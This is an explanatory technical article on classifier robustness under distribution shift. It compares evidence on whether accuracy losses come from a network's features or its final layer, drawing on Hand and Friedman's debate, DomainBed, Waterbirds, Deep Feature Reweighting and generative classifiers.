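# Better features or better classifiers under distribution shift

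## Distribution shift and the two parts of a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a species for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Engineers train it on labelled examples and then test it, usually on other examples from the same source. The inputs it receives in use tend to be different, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or customers change their habits, and accuracy that was high in testing falls. Researchers call this difference between the training data and later data *distribution shift*. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a shifted distribution.

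Most modern image and text classifiers are neural networks, which divide naturally into two parts. The larger part turns the input into a list of numbers, the *features*. A small final part, the *head*, turns those numbers into a score for each label. When accuracy falls under shift, either part could be the cause. Fitting a new head can take minutes, while better features may require a new network and far more data. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski wrote in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested which part was the main cause.

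### Features, heads and how they get their weights

A predictor can be written as f(x) = w(φ(x)), where φ computes the features and w is the head. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls φ the "featurizer" and w the "classifier". This usage is common but can be confusing, because "classifier" also refers to all of f. "Head" is a less ambiguous term for w, as is "backbone" for the part of the network that computes φ.

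ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), shows clearly how a network divides into features and a classifier, or head. Given an image of 224 by 224 pixels, its last convolutional block outputs a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the 49 positions leaves 2,048 features. The head is a single linear layer that converts these into 1,000 scores, one for each class of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the head has about two million weights (2,048 × 1,000). Depending on its weight, a feature can only raise a class's score, lower it, or have no effect. Treating only the last layer as the head is a convention, and counting the last two layers instead would change some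 of what follows.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction on one example is. It updates the backbone and head together. The formula does not distinguish cues that will still work on future data from cues that happen to work in this dataset, so the model can learn any cue that lowers the average loss.

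People rarely train a ResNet-50 from scratch for a small task. They start with a network that has had *pretraining* on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, replace its 1,000-way head with one that fits the new labels, and continue training all the weights on the new data, which is called *fine-tuning*. A *linear probe* takes less compute because it keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a linear head. *Last-layer retraining* combines the two. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes a version that fine-tunes the whole network as usual, discards the head, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which the misleading cue no longer tracks the label. The features of a fine-tuned network come from both pretraining and fine-tuning. To attribute a result to one of them, researchers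 have to remove the other, as Kirichenko and colleagues did in some of their runs.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), factors as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). The standard kinds of shift each correspond to a change in one factor.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but the rule from input to label, P(y | x), does not. For example, when a driving system trained on daytime footage is used at night, pedestrians look different but should still be labeled as pedestrians. In *label shift*, the class frequencies P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. A program trained in summer to tell flu from a cold by symptoms will be used on far more flu cases in January, but flu causes the same symptoms in both seasons. In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, so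 P(y | x) changes. A house price that counted as "expensive" in 1990 may count as a bargain now.

*Domain shift* is a looser term for whatever changes when the data come from a new source. If a model is trained on one hospital's scans and used in another, the machines, patients and diagnostic practices may all differ at once.

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but breaks later. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs of a tench show a fisherman holding the fish. A network can do well on these photographs by detecting the fisherman, but it will then fail on a tench in a pond. The fisherman is a *spurious feature*, while the shape of the fish is a *core feature* because its link to the label survives the shift.

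### The test beds

Much of the evidence comes from a few public benchmarks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

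The 4,795 training images fall into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the same four counts to the groups differently, but Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the 56 are the waterbirds on land.

The usual score on Waterbirds is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the four groups. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average hides the failure because they weighted each group by its share of the training data, and the two rare groups make up only 240 of the 4,795 training images. A model that used only the background would get about 95% on that average and zero on both rare groups. The trained network classified every training image correctly,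 including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% on the worst group from ordinary training with different settings, so comparisons between papers need some care.

Waterbirds also shows that the same shift can be classified in different ways, depending on what counts as the input. It is a covariate shift if the input is the whole image, because a gull in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird and such pictures have only become common. If the input is just the background, it is a concept shift, because 85% of water scenes in training contain a waterbird (1,057 of 1,241), while the background in the test set carries no information about the bird. A head receives only features, so the kind of shift it faces depends partly on what the backbone passes on.

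Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into domains. The domains of PACS, for example, are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The experimenter trains on all but one domain, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judge that in six of the datasets the domain changes how images look but probably not which label is correct. In the seventh, a set of tinted handwritten digits called Colored MNIST, the domain changes the relation between image and label.

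The ImageNet variants are test sets for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of all 1,000. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so that network's score is low by design. Accuracy can drop a lot on the variants. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 scores 76.0% on ImageNet and 23.8% on ImageNet-R. Since models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on the variants too, researchers often look at *effective robustness*, the out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts.

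### Three things people mean by a better classifier

Much of the disagreement over features and classifiers comes from an ambiguity in the second word.

A better classifier can mean a better rule for the same inputs. For example, a bank that holds a dozen facts about each loan applicant might replace logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees. The inputs and training data stay the same, and only the family of rules changes.

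A better classifier can mean a better final layer on frozen features. The layer still computes a weighted sum of the features, but with different weights, often because the engineer has new data to fit them on, such as pictures in which the background is no longer correlated with the kind of bird.

A better classifier can also mean a network trained with an objective meant to make the whole network robust. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-performing group, so that training minimises max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g]. Several methods in DomainBed instead push the features of different domains towards the same distribution. Another, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features on which the same linear head is the best choice in every training domain. People describe the resulting networks as robust classifiers, but these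 objectives normally retrain the backbone as well as the head, and some are aimed mainly at the backbone.

Evidence about one of these approaches does not carry over to the others. Refitting the head could still help even if robust objectives barely beat ordinary training. And if refitting helps a great deal, the gain may have come from the new data, so it doesn't show that a cleverer rule would have found good weights from the original training data. The approaches can also overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues took objectives that others had designed for whole networks and applied them to a linear head alone, on frozen features.

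### Feature error and head error

We can make the question more precise by splitting the test error into two parts. Let E(w, φ) be the error of head w on features φ, measured on the shifted distribution. The *feature error* is the lowest value of E(v, φ) over all linear heads v, or the error that would remain with the best linear head. The *head error* is E(w, φ) minus the feature error.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a backbone computes only two features, each either +1 or −1. The bird cue matches the true label 90% of the time in both training and test, while the background cue matches it 95% of the time in training and 50% in the test. Assume that the classes are equally common and the cues err independently. With plenty of data, logistic regression weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right in training, which is log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 for the bird and log(0.95/0.05)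 ≈ 2.9 for the background. Because the background weight is larger, the classifier follows the background cue whenever the two disagree, so its error is 5% in training and 50% in the test. The best head for the test distribution would follow the bird cue and err 10% of the time, so the feature error is 10 points and the head error is the remaining 40.

Now let someone improve the bird cue and fit the head exactly as before.

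| Reliability of the bird cue | Feature error | Head error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 94% | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| 97% | 3% | 0% | 3% |

Improving the bird cue from 90% to 94% does not reduce the error, because the background still has the larger weight. At 97% the bird cue has the larger weight (about 3.5), and the head error vanishes even though the head is still fitted the same way. Keeping the original features and fitting the head on images with unrelated backgrounds would have cut the error from 50% to 10%. Real networks have thousands of graded features, so their error will not change this abruptly, but I expect that the value of better features often depends on how the head uses them.

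Measuring the split on a real network requires labelled data from the shifted distribution. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on DomainBed's training domains, froze it, and fitted a linear head on images from all domains, including the test domain. They then scored it on other images from the test domain. They call this "cheating", since the real task provides no test-domain data. They note that such a head gives only a lower bound on what the features allow. If the correct label is "waterbird" exactly when two features have the same sign, no linear head gets more than three of the four sign combinations right, while a small nonlinear one gets all four. A few hundred images are also not many for fitting weights on 2,048 features, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. A low score from a refitted head is therefore much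 weaker evidence about the features than a high one, and measured feature error will tend to be too high and measured head error too low.

End-to-end training creates a different difficulty because it changes both parts at once. At each training step, the correction to the features passes through the head. For a linear head with weight matrix W and the usual softmax loss, this correction is Wᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y marks the correct class. A feature to which the head gives almost no weight receives almost no correction, so a different head early in training leads to different features later. If a new objective raises out-of-distribution accuracy from 70% to 75%, we can't tell from that increase alone whether the features improved, the head improved, or the two just suit each other better. Finding out requires freezing the backbones trained with the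 old and new objectives, fitting a new head on each with the same data and method, and comparing the resulting classifiers.

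## The view that new classifiers and training objectives add little

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, by the statistician David Hand (2006), argued that much of the reported progress in classification disappears in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) similarly reported that, for neural networks, objectives designed for distribution shift did no better than ordinary training. Their finding is broader because a training objective can change the features, while the rules Hand compared all used the same inputs.

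### Hand's argument and Friedman's reply

Hand begins by arguing that people capture the largest pattern first when they build a model, so each refinement has less error left to remove. Suppose that always guessing the more common class gives 40% error and a simple rule reduces this to 15%. All later refinements together can reduce the error by at most 15 percentage points, and usually less, because the inputs rarely determine the class completely.

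To measure this, Hand picked ten datasets at random and compared the error of always guessing the most common class, the error of linear discriminant analysis, and the lowest error he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, all with the same shape, and separates them with flat boundaries. The table shows five of the ten datasets, and its last column is calculated from his figures.

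| Dataset | Guessing | Linear | Best method | Share of possible gain from linear | Linear errors per best-method error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satimage | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Splice | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

In seven of the ten, the linear rule achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement, and its lowest share was 85%. If anything, the comparison favours complicated methods, because the best published result is the best of many attempts.

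The remaining gains are real if future data come from the training distribution, an assumption Hand suspected was more often false than true. His main example uses loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear discriminant and a decision tree on every other customer among the first 5,000, then tracked the cost of their errors up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead was fading by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, and the bank couldn't know who had repaid until they ended. By then it would have reached roughly the 40,000th customer, so the tree would have gone into service just as its advantage was running out. Hand attributes this to complicated models fitting the finer details of a distribution, which are the most likely to change. His example can illustrate this mechanism, but one dataset and one pair of methods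 aren't enough to show how common it is.

Selection distorts training data even when nothing changes over time. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepts repay but not whether those it rejects would have, and its rule has to work on all applicants. The one exception Hand allows is when selection depends on the inputs alone, the inputs include everything relevant to the class, and the model can represent the true rule. Selection does no harm in this benign case of covariate shift, but he thought it would be risky to claim that these conditions hold.

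Labels and costs are uncertain too. A lender may define default as three months in arrears and later prefer four. Labelling errors also matter when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. If a fraction δ of each class carries the wrong label, true odds of r appear as (r + ε)/(εr + 1), where ε = δ/(1 − δ), which pulls them towards 1. Suppose a bank lends only when the odds of repayment exceed 10 to 1. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong without the bank knowing, it would approve only applicants whose true odds exceed 21 to 1, even with a perfectly fitted model. An error of that size could easily outweigh the difference between two good models.

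Hand makes a related point about weights that also applies to heads. When all the inputs correlate positively, any two sets of non-negative weights give similar scores, so careful tuning gains little. This is the *flat maximum effect*. For standardised inputs, the correlation between an equally weighted score and any other score with non-negative weights is at least the smallest row average of the inputs' correlation matrix. But a shift can destroy the correlations this guarantee depends on. In the earlier example with a bird cue and a background cue, the two correlate at 0.72 in training, so the bound is 0.86 and the weights hardly seem to matter. In the test, the cues are uncorrelated and the bound drops to 0.5. The error there was 10% or 50%, depending on the weights.

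In *Comment*, a reply published with Hand's paper, Jerome Friedman (2006) accepted most of the premises but rejected the conclusion. He compared methods by the ratio of their error rates, and in six of the ten datasets the linear rule made at least 45% more errors than the best method. If a zip-code reader makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail, however much better than guessing the reader is. Friedman also doubted that older methods withstand drift better. Modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, and an analyst who expects drift can tighten that limit. He agreed, however, that obtaining representative training data generally matters more than choosing a classifier.

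Hand replied in *Rejoinder* (2006) that he and Friedman were describing the same glass as half empty and half full. He thought ratios of error rates make sense where distributions are fairly stable, as with zip codes. Where distributions change, he would put little trust even in a cut in error from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a slight shift could outweigh it. He conceded that he had no long list of failures by complex models, since for any example someone could build a more elaborate model that allowed for the drift. He also claimed that the way to improve a classifier dramatically is to add well-chosen variables, which probably gains more than "juggling with classification rules".

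This is an early statement of the case for better features, though Hand offered it from experience and added that it depends on the application. His own algebra also shows a limit, which is that a new variable has to carry information that the existing ones lack. In a regression where every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor, the first explains 25% of the variance, the second a further 8% and the third 4%.

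### Training objectives on DomainBed

Hand thought that simple rules do well because people choose input variables they already expect to separate the classes. People don't choose pixels that way, so the backbone of a neural network has to construct the useful variables. A new training method therefore has more room to improve results than a new rule had in Hand's examples.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including group DRO, invariant risk minimisation and CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains. Earlier researchers had tuned their methods in different ways, and some did not report how, so they might have used test data. In their benchmark, DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 randomly drawn settings of every method for each held-out domain. They set aside 20% of each domain's images to choose among these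 settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared training methods on seven datasets, choosing settings by accuracy on images from the training domains. Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the best method, and 65.5% for group DRO, the worst. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier averages on all four datasets for which they made that comparison, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They attributed this mostly to a larger backbone, stronger augmentation (random crops and colour changes during training) and careful tuning, and noted that rival methods might gain from the same changes.

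Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label changes across domains, is an exception to the averages. With settings chosen using labelled test-domain images, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. With settings chosen using only training-domain images, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The objective could produce a much better network, but accuracy on the training domains could not be used to find the settings that would do so. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from DomainBed that objectives have no effect. DomainBed also scores only finished networks, so it does not assess the features separately, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did by refitting the heads.

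### Comparisons with newer backbones

Tuning still accounts for some large differences. On TerraIncognita, DomainBed's set of wildlife-camera photographs, the published figures are 56.4% for a method called IB-ERM and 46.1% for ordinary training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both and got 50.3% and 49.0%, reducing the lead from about ten points to about one.

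Changing the backbone can improve accuracy as much as changing the training objective. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training averages 59.8% over four DomainBed datasets. Invariant risk minimisation averages 52.2%, and SAGM, a newer objective, averages 61.9%. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, also averages 61.9% with ordinary training, although it does worse than the ResNet-50 on TerraIncognita (42.0% against 47.2%).

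*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) shows the contrast more sharply, using linear classifiers on pretrained features. It compares ordinary training with training that also uses information about each image's domain. With a small DINOv2 model, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, the domain information raises accuracy on PACS from 87.6% to 89.0%. With the large DINOv2 model, ordinary training reaches 96.1%, and the domain information adds only 0.2 points. With a large CLIP model, which learned from images paired with captions, both methods score 98.6%. That score leaves almost no room for any method to help, and CLIP's pretraining data may have included many cartoons and sketches like those in PACS.

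Friedman advised ignoring the winner of a comparison, which is often the authors' favourite, and looking at how the other methods rank. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that its own method clearly beats a linear probe on every backbone, but that the margins of other leading methods often shrink to nearly zero or turn negative on strong backbones. The pattern also holds without pretraining. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trained networks from random weights and found no objective that significantly beat ordinary training overall. The closest, ERM++, gained 0.8 points.

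Some papers report larger gains. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that its method scores 4.1 points higher than ordinary training across five DomainBed datasets. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) reports improving a fine-tuned CLIP model by 1.1 points on a different selection of datasets. In both cases, the method's developers ran the comparison.

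Gains also tend to look bigger over a weak baseline. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of roughly 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets, but its ordinary training averages 62.2% on PACS, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 in DomainBed. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned end to end, with photographs as the held-out domain, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. Photographs are an easy test for a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this result doesn't show how the method would do on sketches after fine-tuning. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), researchers have done little to apply the older domain-matching objectives directly to CLIP, and doing so naively risks erasing what CLIP learned in pretraining.

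### Generative classifiers

The best recent case against this view comes from *generative classifiers*. An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and picks the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). Generative classifiers are an old idea, and Hand's linear discriminant analysis is one example.

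Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify an image, they added noise to it, used the network to estimate that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the lowest average error over many noise samples. For text, they trained a small language model with the label placed before each comment, and chose the label that made the comment most probable. Because the diffusion model has to model the whole picture, it must learn the bird as well as the background, even when the background may be enough to predict the label.

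Besides Waterbirds, they used four benchmarks. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and very few of the blond people in its training set are men. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW consists of satellite images, with shifts across regions and years. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether online comments are toxic. The authors trained all the classifiers from scratch and tuned them without information about the shift. The scores under shift are worst-group accuracies, except on Camelyon17, where the score is accuracy on slides from the fourth hospital.

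| Benchmark | Ordinary training, under shift | Best discriminative method, under shift | Generative, under shift | Ordinary training, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
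| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifier does best under shift on all five datasets, though by only half a point on CelebA. Its Waterbirds result looks less impressive compared with the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained ResNet-50. The diffusion model also benefited somewhat from pretraining, because it worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. With a simple encoder fitted to each dataset instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, but its accuracy on Camelyon17 rose to 93.8%.

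Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy under shift against in-distribution accuracy for many training runs. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly Camelyon17, the generative classifiers showed effective robustness relative to discriminative ones. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds followed the same line, with the generative ones further along it. Model size does not seem to explain the results. The diffusion network has 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did not catch up.

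Results for ImageNet classes are less favourable. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to alter pictures gradually, for example by adding snow or turning them into cartoons. On about 12,000 images with these two shifts, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average. A supervised vision transformer lost 7, and one pretrained with MAE, a method that reconstructs hidden parts of images, lost 5. The test used generated images and covered only two shifts, but results on existing test sets are also mixed. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), a diffusion classifier beats all but one of the discriminative models on ImageNet-Sketch, while discriminative models stay ahead on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. A possible explanation for these results is that generative classifiers help mainly against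 spurious cues, whereas snow hides or alters the core features.

A generative classifier may be a better rule or a source of better features. Li and colleagues analysed a toy problem in which only the rule changes. Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression receive the same core feature, spurious feature and 1,024 noise features, and both fit a linear rule. With as few as 16 training examples, discriminant analysis gives the spurious feature almost no weight, while logistic regression relies on it until it has thousands of examples. Changing how the head is fitted can therefore remove head error, even with the same features and data. This works only if the core feature is very consistent. When Li and colleagues raised its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

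In the neural networks, the features probably change too. A discriminative network gets almost no further correction from examples it already classifies confidently, even if it relies on a spurious cue to classify them. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found that the training signal from majority examples soon vanished in the discriminative model but persisted in the generative one.

Another of their experiments gives the rule some support. They trained a language model to predict each comment and then its label, so it had to model the text but still classified in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same architecture. They concluded that learning to model the text does not by itself improve performance. But these scores measure the whole network, so errors in the head could hide an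 improvement in the features. Refitting the head on balanced comments would help to separate head error from feature quality. The CNS-Bench result is a reason to try this, because the transformer that lost the least accuracy had learned its features by reconstructing images and still used an ordinary discriminative head.

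## The view that ordinary training learns the right features and the head misuses them

In 2022 two research groups independently tested the features separately from the head, which whole-network scores don't do. They kept the features from ordinary training, fitted only a new head, and measured how much of the accuracy lost under shift they recovered. Rosenfeld and colleagues recovered most of it on DomainBed, as did Kirichenko and colleagues on datasets with spurious correlations. Both groups concluded that ordinary training often learns features good enough for the shifted data, and that the main problem is the weights the head gives them. If so, retraining a whole network with a robust objective is much more work than the problem requires, because the last layer is the main part that needs fixing.

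### A refitted head on DomainBed

For each held-out domain, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared three classifiers. The first was an ordinary classifier, fine-tuned on the training domains alone. The second, the "cheating" classifier described earlier, kept the first one's features frozen and fitted a new linear head on images from every domain. The third was a whole network trained on every domain, which removes the shift. If ordinary training had learned features that fail on a new domain, the second classifier should have done little better than the first and much worse than the third.

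Instead, it scored roughly 10 to 15 points above the best methods of the time. It usually came close to the third classifier, though it fell about 5 points short on a few domains and beat it on some. By this measure, most of the error from the shift was head error, and the small remainder was feature error.

The refitted head might have done well only because a linear head can fit almost any rule if it has enough features to combine, even features that nobody trained for the task. In that case, a refitted head would do well on any sufficiently large network, and its success would not be evidence about ordinary training. To test this, they repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned on the training domains. The new head had the same number of features and the same labelled images, but it did not reliably do well. Fine-tuning on the training domains must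 therefore have added something that carried over to a domain the network had never seen. On PACS, for example, this would mean that fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons also made the classes easier to separate in sketches.

A better head could gain the 10 to 15 points, but finding it may require labelled images from the test domain. When Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted heads on the frozen features using only the training domains, the gains were much smaller. Their method, DARE, rescales each domain's features to a common covariance, then fits one head for all domains. Averaged over domains, it beat an ordinary head by 3.2 points on Office-Home, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on PACS, and lost by 0.2 on VLCS. Invariant risk minimisation, applied only to the head, gained 1.9 points on DomainNet.

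Good head weights for the test domain exist, but the training domains contain too little information to identify them. This helps explain why the head error can be large even though robust objectives have performed poorly on DomainBed.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues first fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds. Without changing the head, they then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

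| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the standard 95% version gained 20 points when tested on images without backgrounds, which brought it within 2 points of a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed.

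Removing the background might also make the pictures easier to classify. The first row suggests that this accounts for about 3 points, since that network had no reason to rely on backgrounds. More surprisingly, the network in the last row got only 75.2% on ordinary images, even though it was fine-tuned on birds against grey and so had no correlation to learn. An unfamiliar background can therefore lower accuracy simply by adding clutter.

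The network's scores also behave as this view predicts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a class's score on a composite picture is close to the sum of its scores on the bird alone and the background alone. The background can therefore outweigh the bird even when the network has recognised the bird correctly.

Their method for changing how the head weights the features, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), is the version of last-layer retraining introduced earlier. It starts with an ordinary training run, which needs no group labels. The engineer then passes a set of held-out images through the frozen backbone and stores the features.

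The next step is to balance those images. The engineer keeps every image from the smallest group and draws an equal number at random from each of the others, so the background no longer predicts the bird. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, fitting the new head means choosing the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where m is the number of balanced images. The first term is the usual logistic loss, and the second is the penalty that removes unhelpful features. Kirichenko and colleagues chose λ, the only setting to tune, by fitting on one half of the held-out images and checking on the other half. They then refitted on all of them, repeated the fit for ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

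In the main experiments, the held-out images came from each benchmark's validation set, which researchers normally use only to choose settings. The next table compares the results with those of ordinary training and three other methods. SSA uses the validation set's group labels to predict the training set's, and JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. CelebA is the hair-colour task, in which blond men make up 1% of the data.

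| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| SSA | Validation, for training | 89.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
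| DFR | Validation, for training | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image and retrains the whole network. DFR has one advantage, though, because it fits weights on validation images that group DRO uses only for tuning. SSA is the fairest comparison because it uses the same information as DFR, and each of the two does better on one dataset.

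Mean accuracy falls by about 4 points on both datasets when DFR replaces the original head. This mean reflects the mix of groups in the training data, where the background is informative. The original head was therefore good for the training distribution, and its use of the features counts as misuse only because the test distribution is different.

The CelebA gain probably comes partly from reducing the head's reliance on gender and partly from correcting class imbalance. Only 15% of the people in the data are blond, and balancing the four groups also balances the two classes. The new head will therefore predict "blond" more often for both men and women, which improves accuracy on blond men even if the head relies on gender as much as before.

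### Refitted heads on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues next tried networks trained on the full ImageNet, where the spurious cue had not been added deliberately. They fitted a head on ordinary images from ImageNet-9, a subset with nine broad classes. The classifier was 92% accurate on objects against black and 86% accurate on objects over randomly chosen backgrounds. Fitting the head on images with random backgrounds instead improved both scores and also helped when the backgrounds were paintings. It did little for the renditions in ImageNet-R, where the main change is to the objects themselves.

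A second experiment concerned texture. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, networks trained on ImageNet usually classify by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. *Shape bias* is the share of such pictures that a classifier labels by shape. Stylized ImageNet replaces the textures in ImageNet pictures with painted ones, so training on it should favour shape. The table also includes ImageNet-C, whose pictures have corruptions such as blur and noise.

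| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New head only, both datasets | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, both datasets | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| New head only, stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Whole network, stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

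The second and third rows use the same training images. The new head alone gains 3.4 of the 3.8 points that retraining the whole network gains on ImageNet-R, but only 0.9 of 5.9 on ImageNet-C. So the backbone seems to have had usable features for cartoons and sculptures but lacked features that withstand blur and noise. In the last two rows, a new head fitted on stylized images raises shape bias to 34.0%, while a network that learned its features from those images reaches 81.4%. The ordinarily trained network had evidently learned some shape features, but far from all that the architecture can learn.

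### What group DRO improves

Group DRO and DFR reach similar scores on Waterbirds, but possibly for different reasons, since group DRO can change the backbone while DFR retrains only the head. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the backbone from that of the head by fitting new heads on networks from ordinary training and from group DRO.

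With their original heads, the ordinary network scored 68.8% on the worst group of Waterbirds and the group DRO network scored 90.6%. With new heads fitted on balanced held-out images, they scored 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO lost its 22-point advantage even though Izmailov and colleagues had tuned group DRO, but not ordinary training, for worst-group accuracy. The researchers also compared several robust methods on four image and two text datasets. After refitting, none of those methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points.

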